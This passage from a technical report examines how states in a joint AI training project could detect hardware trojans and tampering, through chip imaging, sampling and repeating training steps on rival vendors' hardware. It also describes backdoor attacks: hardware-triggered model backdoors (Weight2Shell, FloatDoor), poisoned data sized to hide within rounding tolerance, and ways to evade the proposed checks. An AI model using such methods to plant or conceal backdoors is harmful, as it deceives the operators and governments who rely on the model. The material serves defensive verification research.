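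This attack requires access to both the weights and the chip. An outside supplier that prepares a customer's model for its own hardware may have both. In a joint project, the design member could also have both, since it makes the accelerators and helps train the model.

### Would this work in a training cluster?

All these attacks on neural networks change the answers of a finished model, and none tampers with training. Replacing 30 weights with fixed values would achieve little early in a training run, because later steps would adjust the rest of the model around them. Engineers also change the architecture and software, which moves weights to different memory addresses. Warnecke and colleagues found that their backdoor still mostly worked after 20 rounds of further training, although this training made only small changes to a finished model.

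A large model is also spread over thousands of chips. A foundry can put the same trojan in every chip at almost no extra cost, since it makes them all from the same pattern, but each chip handles only part of the model or part of the data. Suppose N chips each calculate a gradient for the same weights, and the cluster takes the average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

If one of N chips adds an error δ, the average changes by only δ ÷ N. To change the average by δ with 1,000 chips, the attacker would have to make that chip's error 1,000 times as large, which engineers would probably notice, or activate the trojan in many chips at once.

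A designer would also have to add the trojan years before the training run, and a foundry months before, when neither could know what model the chips would train.

A programmable trojan loosens this last constraint because the attacker can send the changes to the chip after the model exists. The changes can be small. The positions of the three bit flips that changed Qwen3-8B's answers, at 37 bits each, would fit in 14 bytes. But that attack was also on a finished model, and the attacker would have to recalculate the positions for each new version.

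The attacker also needs a way to reach the trojan after the chip has been installed. The design member can reach it through the firmware and drivers it writes, but with that access it would seldom need a trojan. The foundry member has a stronger motive because it has no official access to the chips after delivery. It could send the trojan instructions in its own jobs on the cluster or in training data it contributes.

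For the foundry member, a general trojan like A2 or the Illinois processor seems more practical than one that targets a model. The trojan would only need to give an ordinary program full control of a server's main processor or of one of the small processors that run an accelerator's firmware. The foundry member could write that program years later, once it knew the model. The program could work higher up the stack, where controlling a model's behaviour is easier, and could act on many servers at once. But it would have to be in memory while it ran, and the other members might find it there.

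## Inspecting chips for trojans

To rule out a hardware trojan, an inspector has to answer three questions, each with its own method:

| Question | Method | What the method cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Is the design honest? | Reviewing the design and proving that it has certain properties | Anything the foundry changed |
| Does the chip match the design? | Taking the chip apart and imaging it | A trojan that is also in the design |
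| Are the installed chips like the inspected ones? | Random sampling, with tamper-evident packaging and records | Any trojan that the imaging missed |

In the three-state cluster, the design member mainly has to check the chips, the foundry member mainly has to check the design, and the server member has to check both.

### Reading the design

Engineers describe a chip in a hardware description language (HDL), which looks much like program code. Design software turns this into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into the layout that the foundry prints. Reviewers would start with the HDL because it is the easiest version to read.

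Formal verification can prove that a circuit has some property for every possible input, such as that a multiplier always returns the right product. But the proof covers only the specified property, so it would not rule out a trojan that leaks data through another wire. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call formal verification labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, though they think AI could reduce the cost.

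AI tools can already find a small trojan in readable code. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) connected language models to open-source chip design tools and tested the combined system on a small encryption circuit with a planted trojan. The trojan activated after three particular bytes in a row, which random inputs would produce about once in 17 million tries. It then leaked the secret key through a status light, one bit at a time.

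The analysis had four stages. A syntax check found no errors. Converting the code into gates revealed seven storage elements that such a circuit shouldn't need. VeriChat then wrote a simulation that sent the trigger bytes, and the key leaked. Finally, VeriChat used formal verification to show that the circuit could violate a rule requiring the light to stay off, although it needed three attempts to write suitable rules.

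This was an easy test because the code contained signal names such as "trojan_armed", and VeriChat could read the trigger bytes in the code before it wrote the simulation. Antipov (2026), in *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ. Новый ИИ-инструмент выявляет их за считанные секунды*, points out that the same team planted the trojan and ran the test, so nobody yet knows how well VeriChat finds unfamiliar trojans. The 87.73% reported in the VeriChat paper is the share of correct factual claims in its answers to 40 questions, not a detection rate. VeriChat ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer models would probably do better. But an accelerator's design is far larger than this circuit, and a competent attacker would choose innocent signal names.

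### Taking a chip apart

Scanning electron microscopes can show the smallest parts of a chip, but only at the surface. A full inspection therefore removes the chip's layers one by one and photographs each, which destroys the chip. In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested a shorter procedure that images only the lowest layer, where the transistors are:

1. Mill away material from the back of the chip.
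2. Dissolve the remaining silicon with a chemical until the underside of the circuit is visible.
3. Take several thousand pictures with the microscope.
4. Join the pictures together, then flip and stretch the result until it lines up with the layout file.
5. Cut out the picture of each standard cell and compare it with the cell that the layout has in that position.

A standard cell is a ready-made block of transistors that carries out a simple logical operation. Its vias, small vertical metal connections, appear as bright dots. Designers put filler cells in unused gaps, so if a logic cell's dots appear where the layout has a filler cell, somebody may have added a circuit. The software looks for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of its type.

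The researchers already had four finished chips and couldn't add trojans to them, so one group, the red team, altered the design files instead. The blue team then had to find where the chips and files differed, without knowing what to look for. The differences for each chip were four added cells and six replaced ones, or 40 changes in total among 3.4 million cells.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
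|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |

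The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and had 517 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. The three misses were all on the 28 nm chip, the most advanced of the four. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that on this chip a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

The procedure would miss a trojan that a foundry added by changing only the wiring above the lowest layer. It would probably also miss the dopant trojan proposed by Becker and colleagues, which leaves every shape unchanged. Other microscope methods can make dopants visible, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive.

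### Cells that look the same

Cleaner pictures might have prevented the three misses. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) investigated this with the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then compared only the positions of the vias. This method found all 24 replaced cells and reduced false alarms at 28 nm from 343 to 91. At 65 nm, however, it produced more than 5,000 false alarms because the software often mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias.

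Some cells do different things but have identical via patterns, so cleaner pictures won't help distinguish them. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, and the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each. Most of the pairs are opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged.

The red team had chosen its replacements at random, whereas a knowledgeable attacker would swap cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues did this in layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor. Replacing two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They didn't manufacture the altered chips. Their trojan had no trigger, so any test that attempted a forbidden operation would have exposed it. A version with a trigger would need many more replacements.

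Designers can remedy this by avoiding the nine cell types in the identical 28 nm pairs, which made a test design only 0.013% larger. A foundry could still insert one of these cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. The design member could adopt this rule without anyone else's cooperation.

### Leading-edge chips and stacked memory

Current accelerators use processes several generations beyond 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike as they shrink, but they studied only one library of 28 nm cells, so this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

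The size of an accelerator is a more certain problem. The largest processor dies measure roughly 800 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm test, imaging one layer of such a die would take:

800 ÷ 0.962 × 36 hours ≈ 30,000 hours

That is almost three and a half years for one microscope, or about two weeks for a hundred. At the same rate per square millimetre, the blue team's original software would produce about 300,000 false alarms. The time and the number of false alarms are probably both underestimates, because smaller cells need finer pictures and more cells fit into the same area. Some of the newest processes also put power wiring on the back of the chip, which would block the view this method needs.

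Packaging multiplies the work of inspection. One accelerator can have eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each with twelve memory dies on top of a base die that controls them, for a total of 104 dies in addition to the processor. Inspectors would have to separate the stacks and image every die, or image samples before packaging and then make sure that nobody swapped the rest.

### Where X-ray imaging stands

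X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they could show all its layers without destroying it. The sharpest method records how a sample scatters the beam at many overlapping points and calculates a three-dimensional image from the results. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reported a resolution of 4 nanometres in 2024. But the sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the researchers had to cut it out of a chip. They also needed a synchrotron, a large research facility that produces very intense X-rays.

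A related method works on flat chips without cutting out a sample. *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler, Odstrcil and Guizar-Sicairos, 2019) used it to view a whole chip volume and then zoom in on chosen regions. The chip was made with a 16 nm process, and the resolution was 18.9 nm.

Laboratory machines are much further behind. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) achieved a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres on a thinned piece of an old 130 nm chip. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours. At that speed, one machine would need more than 2,000 years to image an 800-square-millimetre die. They think the same image quality was possible in under two hours, but the die would still take several centuries. For now, X-rays are more useful for checking a small, important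 part of a chip than a whole accelerator.

### From the scan back to the design

Baker and colleagues propose a way to look for hardware backdoors at scale. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, remove and scan their layers, and check that the silicon matches the claimed layout. They would also check that the layout matches the claimed netlist, with no extra analogue parts such as the capacitor in the A2 trojan.

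Inspectors could save time by scanning different layers on separate copies of the chip, scanning several samples at once and using many electron beams. These measures would require more equipment and destroy more chips. Inspectors could also scan only the part that handles security, but they would then miss a trojan in the arithmetic circuits. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may also have to scan the memory that holds a chip's startup firmware, because malicious firmware could falsely report that it is clean, a problem they compare with Thompson's compiler.

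Showing that a scanned layout matches the HDL that reviewers have read is still an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Inspectors could run the design software again and compare the layouts, but the software may produce a different layout each time, and running it on a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Tampered design software could also add the same trojan again, as a tampered compiler would. Inspectors could instead reconstruct the netlist from the scan, but they would then have to prove that an enormous number of unnamed gates do what the HDL describes.

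### How many chips to inspect

Since imaging destroys chips, inspectors can examine only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which the supplier delivers a batch, the inspectors pick some chips at random to destroy, and the buyer uses the rest. The supplier can't know in advance which chips the inspectors will pick.

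Suppose that n chips are bad and the inspectors examine a share p of all chips. Each bad chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply this formula to small security processors that would govern AI chips. They suggest testing 1 device in 1,000 and imaging only some of those. Their footnote mislabels the formula as the probability that no bad chip is sampled, but their result of 63% for 1,000 bad chips is correct.

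For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the formula gives:

| Bad chips | Chance of catching one by inspecting 1 in 1,000 | Share to inspect for a 95% chance | Chips destroyed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 100 | 10% | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 26% | about 26,000 |

Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 accelerator. At that price, inspecting 1 in 1,000 of 100,000 accelerators would destroy $3 million worth of chips, and inspecting 26% would destroy about $780 million worth.

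Sampling works best against a foundry that alters its standard pattern, because every chip then has the trojan and one good inspection is enough to find it. It is least effective against someone who swaps a few chips after manufacture. Ten swapped chips would have little influence on a gradient averaged over 100,000, but they might be enough to take control of a few servers.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If a trojan consists of cells that look like the originals, inspectors will miss it however many chips they destroy.

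Inspectors also need evidence that nobody swapped the remaining chips. Aarne and Petrie recommend tamper-evident packaging and assigning chips to customers at random, so that an attacker can't direct a bad batch to one buyer. Inspectors can also identify some chips by tiny, random manufacturing differences that are very hard to copy. This could show that a chip is the one that left the factory, but not that it was free of trojans at the time. In the joint cluster, inspectors could avoid much of the problem by choosing their samples from servers already in use. They would have to repeat this after major repairs, because the server member replaces failed parts.

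### Showing the design to inspectors

Most of these checks require the design member to reveal some of its most valuable secrets. The foundry member already has the layout but not the HDL, and the server member has neither. Inspectors could read the layout and HDL at the design member's offices, as they might for closed compilers. Baker and colleagues also suggest technology that compares confidential files without revealing them, but it would have to run on hardware that all sides already trust. They note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, which may make disclosure less harmful than it seems, though this is unlikely to persuade a company.

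Some checks need less information. The blue team's comparison used only the type and position of each cell, and the researchers published reduced design files that were enough for others to repeat it. Inspectors with no layout could compare sampled chips with one another, which might reveal a swapped chip but not a trojan present in every chip. The design member could compare scans with its own layout in private, but its partners would then have to trust its report of the result.

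## Repeating a training computation on rival hardware

Diverse double-compiling tests a compiler by repeating its work with an unrelated compiler. Members of a joint project could test their accelerators in much the same way, by repeating some training steps on chips from a rival supplier and comparing the results. They wouldn't have to open a chip or read its firmware, and the comparison would cover drivers, kernels, memory and silicon together.

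Suppose the main cluster saves the model's weights W before and after a training step. The checkers load the earlier weights onto a rival machine, with the same batch of data and the same random numbers, and repeat the step:

W_main = step(W, batch) on the main cluster

W_check = step(W, batch) on the rival machine

accept the step if |W_main − W_check| ≤ ε for every weight

Here ε is the largest difference they are willing to accept. The comparison is good evidence only if four premises hold:

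1. The members can specify the same computation for both machines.
2. Honest machines give results that agree closely enough.
3. A tampered machine's results differ by more than that.
4. The two suppliers do not share the tampering.

Specifying the same computation is mostly an engineering problem. Nvidia has its own 4-bit number format, and AMD's MI300X uses different 8-bit formats from Nvidia's, according to Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *MMA-Sim*. A rival chip can usually hold such numbers in a wider format without changing their values, though it will run more slowly. Huawei's chips also lack some operations that Nvidia's support, so engineers would have to write replacements.

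### Why honest machines disagree

Because computers round as they add, the order of addition can change a result. Kernels split long sums among a chip's arithmetic units, and chips of different sizes split them differently. Some kernels add partial results in whatever order they finish, so even the same machine can give different answers from run to run unless engineers turn this off. The cluster then adds gradients from thousands of chips in an order that depends on how they are connected.

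Two accelerators from the same vendor can give different results for a simple sum. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added up the squares of the entries in a 100 by 100 matrix where every entry was 0.01. The exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 gave 0.99999905.

The matrix units, the circuits that do most of an accelerator's multiplication, also follow different rules. Vendors don't publish these rules, so Xie and colleagues fed the units carefully chosen numbers and worked out the rules from the answers. They needed nine different algorithms to describe the Nvidia and AMD units they studied. One of their examples is:

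2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001

When AMD's MI300X does this calculation with 16-bit inputs, it gives −0.25, whereas units that round differently give 0. The AMD unit aligns all the numbers with the largest one, about 4.2 million, and at that scale it can represent the last term only in multiples of 0.25. It then rounds −0.000001 down to −0.25. Because it always rounds down, its errors are biased downward instead of averaging out.

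Some differences between chips are large enough to affect training even when nobody has tampered with the hardware. Xie and colleagues write that developers at the Chinese company DeepSeek lost accuracy because Nvidia's Hopper chips add up products of 8-bit numbers with too little precision. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips keep 25 binary places in these sums instead of 13.

Small differences also grow over a training run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained an image classifier and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software version and random seed each time. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights, but the weights from different types moved further apart as training went on. Members therefore can't check a finished model by training a second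 one on rival chips and comparing the two.

Faulty chips add accidental errors through silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates a wrong result and reports no error. Google wrote in its 2023 report on its Gemini models that it expected this to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 accelerators, counting only the cases its engineers identified.

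If a comparison fails, the members should first repeat the step on the suspect chip and on others of the same type. An error that appears on only one chip probably comes from a defect in that chip, while one that appears on every chip of that type suggests a problem in the design or the software. A saboteur could make tampering look like a defect by activating it in only one chip, so the members should keep any chip that fails.

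### Making the results comparable

Reloading the main cluster's saved weights before each repeated step limits the growth of rounding differences to a single step, but it requires more storage. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100.

Verde is a procedure for finding which of two machines made an error. Both machines train the same model and send a referee fingerprints of their checkpoints. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree, and both machines re-run the next stretch with checkpoints closer together. They repeat this until they find the first step on which they differ. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the machines re-run less than 6% of the training. They then compare fingerprints of every operation within that step,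 and the referee recalculates only the first operation whose fingerprints differ.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, so a joint project could use an ordinary processor, or several that different members had bought separately. The project would then need much less of the mutually trusted infrastructure that Scher and Thiergart called for. The referee also discourages false alarms, since it would trace an invented mismatch to the member that invented it. But it settles only disagreements, so it would not catch an error if both machines gave the same wrong answer.

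Verde works only if honest machines produce identical results, bit for bit. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that adds the terms within each entry of a matrix product in a fixed order. Each entry is a separate sum, so the chip can still calculate many entries at once. With RepOps, training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older and smaller accelerator.

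A large project would face a far higher overhead than that. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, because most chips follow a common standard for them, and this rules out the fast matrix units on Nvidia hardware. At peak speed, an A100 does 16-bit matrix arithmetic 16 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The members would also have to use RepOps for the whole run, because a repeated step can't match bit for bit unless the original used the same order of operations. The published speed tests cover only single Nvidia chips, and the library does not yet support training across several accelerators.

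Srivastava and colleagues instead recorded how the first machine rounded. Their trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most of the differences between machines. Differences can remain when a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if one machine gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the checker rounds the same way when its own value is close to the boundary.

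With this method, all three types of GPU produced identical models. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the checker 1.3 to 1.7 times. The record for GPT-2 took up about 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a run of 260 billion tokens would produce about 9 petabytes, and a larger model would need more space per token. Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees the differences will always be small enough for rounding to remove.

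In exact emulation, a program on another kind of machine imitates the first vendor's arithmetic, including its odd rounding. This adds no work to the original run. Xie and colleagues' simulator matched real Nvidia and AMD chips bit for bit in over a million random tests of each matrix instruction, apart from the internal codes for some invalid results. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) provides models for nine Nvidia GPUs up to the B200, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) does the same for AMD's matrix units. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

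Emulation is slow, so it suits short extracts or the single operation a referee has to check. It also requires the order in which the kernels and the network combined their partial sums, which vendors of closed libraries don't disclose. Because researchers learned the arithmetic by observing real chips, an emulator would reproduce any tampering that was always active. It would not reproduce a trojan with a rare trigger, since random tests would almost certainly never set it off. If that trigger appeared in a repeated training step, the emulator's correct result would differ from the chip's and reveal the tampering.

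| Method | Cost to the original run | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from a shared checkpoint | Storage | Small rounding differences remain |
| Fixed order of addition (RepOps) | 67% more time in the best training test, plus the loss of fast low-precision arithmetic | Published speed tests only on single Nvidia GPUs |
| Recorded rounding | 20–40% more time; very large records | Needs 64-bit arithmetic, which is slow on many AI chips |
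| Exact emulation | None | Slow; needs the order of every sum |
| Tolerance band | None | Tampering can hide inside it |

### What could fit inside the tolerance

A tolerance band takes the fewest resources and is the easiest method to use across vendors. The members measure how much results from untampered machines usually differ, set the tolerance ε a little higher, and accept any result within it. Whether this catches tampering depends on what they compare.

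An attacker could swap poisoned documents into the training data on its way to the accelerator. The documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so one would make up about 0.04% of a batch of 4 million tokens. Rounding a number to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can change it by up to 0.4%. One poisoned document might therefore change the combined gradient by less than ordinary rounding does, although unusual text can affect the gradient more than its length would suggest.

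The members can avoid this problem by comparing each server's gradient before the network combines the gradients. If 1,000 servers share the batch equally, each handles 4,000 tokens, and the poisoned document makes up 42% of one server's share. Rounding could hardly explain a change that large.

The checkers would also have to repeat the right steps. If they re-run 1% of steps, the formula used earlier for sampling chips gives a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned documents, provided each is in a different step. If the attacker packs the documents into ten steps, the chance falls to about 10%. The main cluster must commit to its checkpoints before the checkers reveal which steps they will repeat.

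An attacker could instead make a tiny change at every step. Restarting from a shared checkpoint makes this easier, because each comparison starts from weights that already contain the earlier tampering. Each new change passes the check, and the changes add up, as in the earlier estimate for a tampered kernel.

To detect this, the members could average the differences over many repeated steps. Averaging over 10,000 steps would shrink random errors to about a hundredth of their usual size and leave any consistent bias in place. But the AMD rounding described above causes a consistent bias even without tampering, so the members would have to calculate that bias with an emulator and subtract it before they accused anyone.

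Recorded rounding leaves less room for tampering, but it still gives the trainer some choices. Srivastava and colleagues found that the checker had to copy about 20 to 25 rounding decisions per step. Even 20 choices allow 2²⁰, or about a million, slightly different results for one step. They argue that a trainer could not use this to plant a backdoor of its choosing, because every result still comes from the agreed code and data, and the models differ less than models trained on differently ordered data. The comparison with data order offers limited reassurance, since an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor by choosing which genuine examples come next. Rounding gives much less control than that, but they do not settle whether it is enough to plant a backdoor.

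Repeating a step shows only that the declared code and data produced the saved weights. Detecting code and data designed to mislead this kind of check is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Members of a joint project can at least read the code and data before training starts.

### One set of weights, two behaviours

A very small difference between chips can completely change what a model does, as the security firm CertiK demonstrated in November 2026. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a language model that behaves normally on an Nvidia accelerator but runs a command on an Apple computer. In the example reported in The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), CertiK entered "hello Mr Andersen" into a Qwen model with the same weights on an Nvidia A100 and a MacBook. The model returned a polite greeting on the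 A100, but on the MacBook it made a coding agent open the Calculator program.

The difference came from how the two machines handle numbers extremely close to zero. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ gave 2⁻¹²⁹ on the A100 and exactly 0 on the Mac. CertiK trained the model to request the program, then trained a part of the network called a gate to suppress the request. The gate depended on one of these tiny numbers, which became zero on the Mac, so the gate stopped working and the request went through.

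Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, had already done something similar with two data-centre accelerators from the same vendor. They first trained a model to amplify the rounding differences between the chips into a clear internal signal, then trained it to write insecure code when the signal indicated an A100. On the same programming tasks, the model wrote vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on an A100 and 15.7% on an H200, compared with 11.8% before the second stage of training. They point out that particular chips are concentrated in particular countries and organisations. An attacker could therefore target one government with insecure code by using its hardware as the trigger.

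When comparing machines from different vendors, the members can't rely on a tolerance band for intermediate values, because 2⁻¹²⁹ is far smaller than any ε they could use. They would also have to compare the model's final behavior. If the model behaved differently on two machines, that wouldn't show that either machine was compromised. In these attacks the backdoor is in the weights and the chips are not compromised, so a careless investigation would wrongly blame a chip supplier.

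A safety test on one vendor's chips may not apply to another's. CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run, which in a joint project could mean testing on every type of chip the members use at home. Using 32-bit arithmetic or removing the smallest tenth of the weights almost completely disabled a simpler version of FloatDoor that added an invisible marker to the model's answers. Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker could plan for these defences, and Möller and colleagues' attacks on image classifiers worked even with 32-bit numbers.

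Someone still has to put the altered weights into the model. If a member replaced a checkpoint with them during the shared run, repeating the step that supposedly produced that checkpoint should reveal a large mismatch. A member that altered the model after training would be harder to catch, because there would be no more training steps to repeat.

### Rivals with the same suppliers

Comparing two machines is much less useful if a common-mode failure could make both wrong in the same way. The classic evidence is the Knight and Leveson experiment mentioned earlier, published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, all from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the cases, roughly ten times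 as many as if their failures had been independent. Some students made the same mistake, and some different mistakes caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

This is less worrying for accidental faults in a training step. The programs gave yes-or-no outputs, so two wrong programs could easily agree. A training step produces billions of numbers, and two unrelated faults would almost never change them in the same way. The greater danger is that a supplier to both machines could deliberately make their errors match.

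| What the two machines share | Example | Could tampering there give matching errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch on Nvidia and AMD chips | Easily, because both machines receive the same altered operations |
| Compiler code | LLVM, which both vendors' compilers use | Yes, if it changes the program before the vendor-specific stages |
| Foundry | TSMC, for Nvidia, AMD and Google | With difficulty, because each chip would need its own trojan |
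| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence | With difficulty, for the same reason |
| Memory | SK hynix and Samsung | With difficulty, because the machines store the weights in different places |

Shared software is therefore a bigger problem than a shared factory. A compromised framework could plant the same backdoor on any number of rival chips, and every comparison would pass. The members can reduce this risk by writing the checking software separately, perhaps with AI, but a model that also wrote the original software could reintroduce the risk.

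A foundry that makes both chips could still get around their different designs. It could put a general trojan in each chip, like the ones that give an ordinary program full control of a processor, and use software on each machine to make the same change to the training data. This requires much more coordination than altering one chip, but the foundry member of the three-state cluster would have years to prepare. To test that member, its partners need rival chips from another foundry.

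Even Huawei's Ascend chips, which seem the obvious choice because SMIC makes them in China, may contain parts made elsewhere. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK hynix in samples of the Ascend 910C. The members would have to check where the parts in their own machines came from rather than rely on the brand. Arun and colleagues note a similar danger at the data-centre level, where separate companies might train in the same third-party facility.

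### Comparisons that people have actually made

The published examples of cross-vendor checking are small. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* trained simple networks to recognise handwritten digits, using two separate sets of compilers, runtimes and kernels, one on a CPU and the other on an AMD GPU. After the first training step, the measured errors agreed to about two parts in ten million for the simplest network, and to about one part in ten thousand for a network with more complicated averaging. When the same compiler produced the programs for AMD and Nvidia chips, their outputs for the simplest network were identical at the first step.

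This is encouraging evidence that uncompromised machines can produce closely matching results, but these networks are tiny and one step shows little about a long run. Loose and colleagues compared more kinds of hardware, including Google's TPUs and processors from Amazon and Alibaba, but they ran an already trained model and wanted to exploit the differences.

Companies that run one model on several vendors' chips could learn more by comparing the outputs. The XLA compiler bug that Anthropic encountered in 2025 affected TPUs, so running the same prompts on another vendor's chips might have revealed it sooner. No one seems to have publicly reported repeating steps from a frontier training run on a rival vendor's accelerators to look for tampering. A company that already trains on two kinds of chip could try this with a few saved checkpoints and publish how much the results differ when there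 is no tampering.

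## What happened when states tried to check one another's equipment

No group of states has publicly tried to verify a shared training cluster. The nearest precedents are Britain's checks on Chinese telecoms equipment, decades of work on instruments for inspecting nuclear warheads, and a dispute between China and Nvidia over an AI chip.

### Britain reads Huawei's source code

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre let British specialists examine the Huawei equipment that British phone and broadband companies were using. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the clearance that Britain requires for regular, unsupervised access to its secrets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the work. From 2014 an oversight board,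 with members from government, the telecoms industry and Huawei, reported on the centre's work every year. The board hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

The inspectors could read source code, request hardware and build copies of British networks for testing. In 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. They reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords, and some serious ones remained in newer versions.

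The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. This judgement covered only the flaws the inspectors had found, so it doesn't prove that Huawei's products contained no backdoor. An attacker might not need one, because the code contained so many ordinary mistakes.

The inspectors also couldn't show that the code they were reading was the code running in British networks. To show this, they needed to build each product from source and get a program equivalent to the one Huawei had released. In a trial with four products, they had a repeatable build of only one, and no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other parts of their networks. They had not finished checking the other three when the board reported.

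The trouble came from how Huawei built its software. The virtual machines on which it compiled programs contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different programs from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time. The NCSC and the centre eventually agreed that it would be better to redesign the whole build process than to continue the trial.

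Huawei made progress in 2020, when it supplied eight product builds that met the NCSC's requirements for linking source code to deployed software, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). It also promised to do the same for all official releases sold to British operators from December 2020. British officials had first demanded proper control over what went into each build ten years earlier. The board still saw no overall improvement in software quality in 2020.

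American sanctions then undermined the arrangement. In May 2020 the United States restricted the use of its technology to make Huawei-designed chips. In its analysis that July, the NCSC said Huawei could fit other companies' processors into its existing products, which the NCSC thought risky given Huawei's record, or develop chips without American technology, which would mean using "unknown and untested tools". The NCSC warned that it might be impossible to gain confidence in the resulting equipment. This is close to the trusting-trust problem, since the inspectors would have learned little about new chip design tools from ten years of reading Huawei's code.

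The sanctions could also have stopped Huawei from sending designs and software to its evaluation centre, because the centre was part of a company on an American trade blacklist. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company.

The NCSC advised operators not to use the redesigned 5G equipment. The government went further and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Legal notices issued to 35 UK operators* (2022) made this a legal requirement and gave the same reason, that the sanctions had made the security of Huawei's products unmanageable. The official case did not depend on the discovery of a backdoor. The United States had also pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, so the effect of the sanctions may not have been the only reason.

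The NCSC would normally have advised against buying Huawei's new fibre broadband equipment too. But Britain had only one other major supplier, and the NCSC thought depending on a single company would be riskier for the time being. A joint project with only one practical source of accelerators would face a similar choice.

### An instrument that both sides have to trust

A future arms treaty might require a state to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors would want to know that the warheads it presented were real. A detector can measure the radiation a warhead emits, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Engineers have therefore worked on information barriers, which process the measurement internally and show only whether the object passes.

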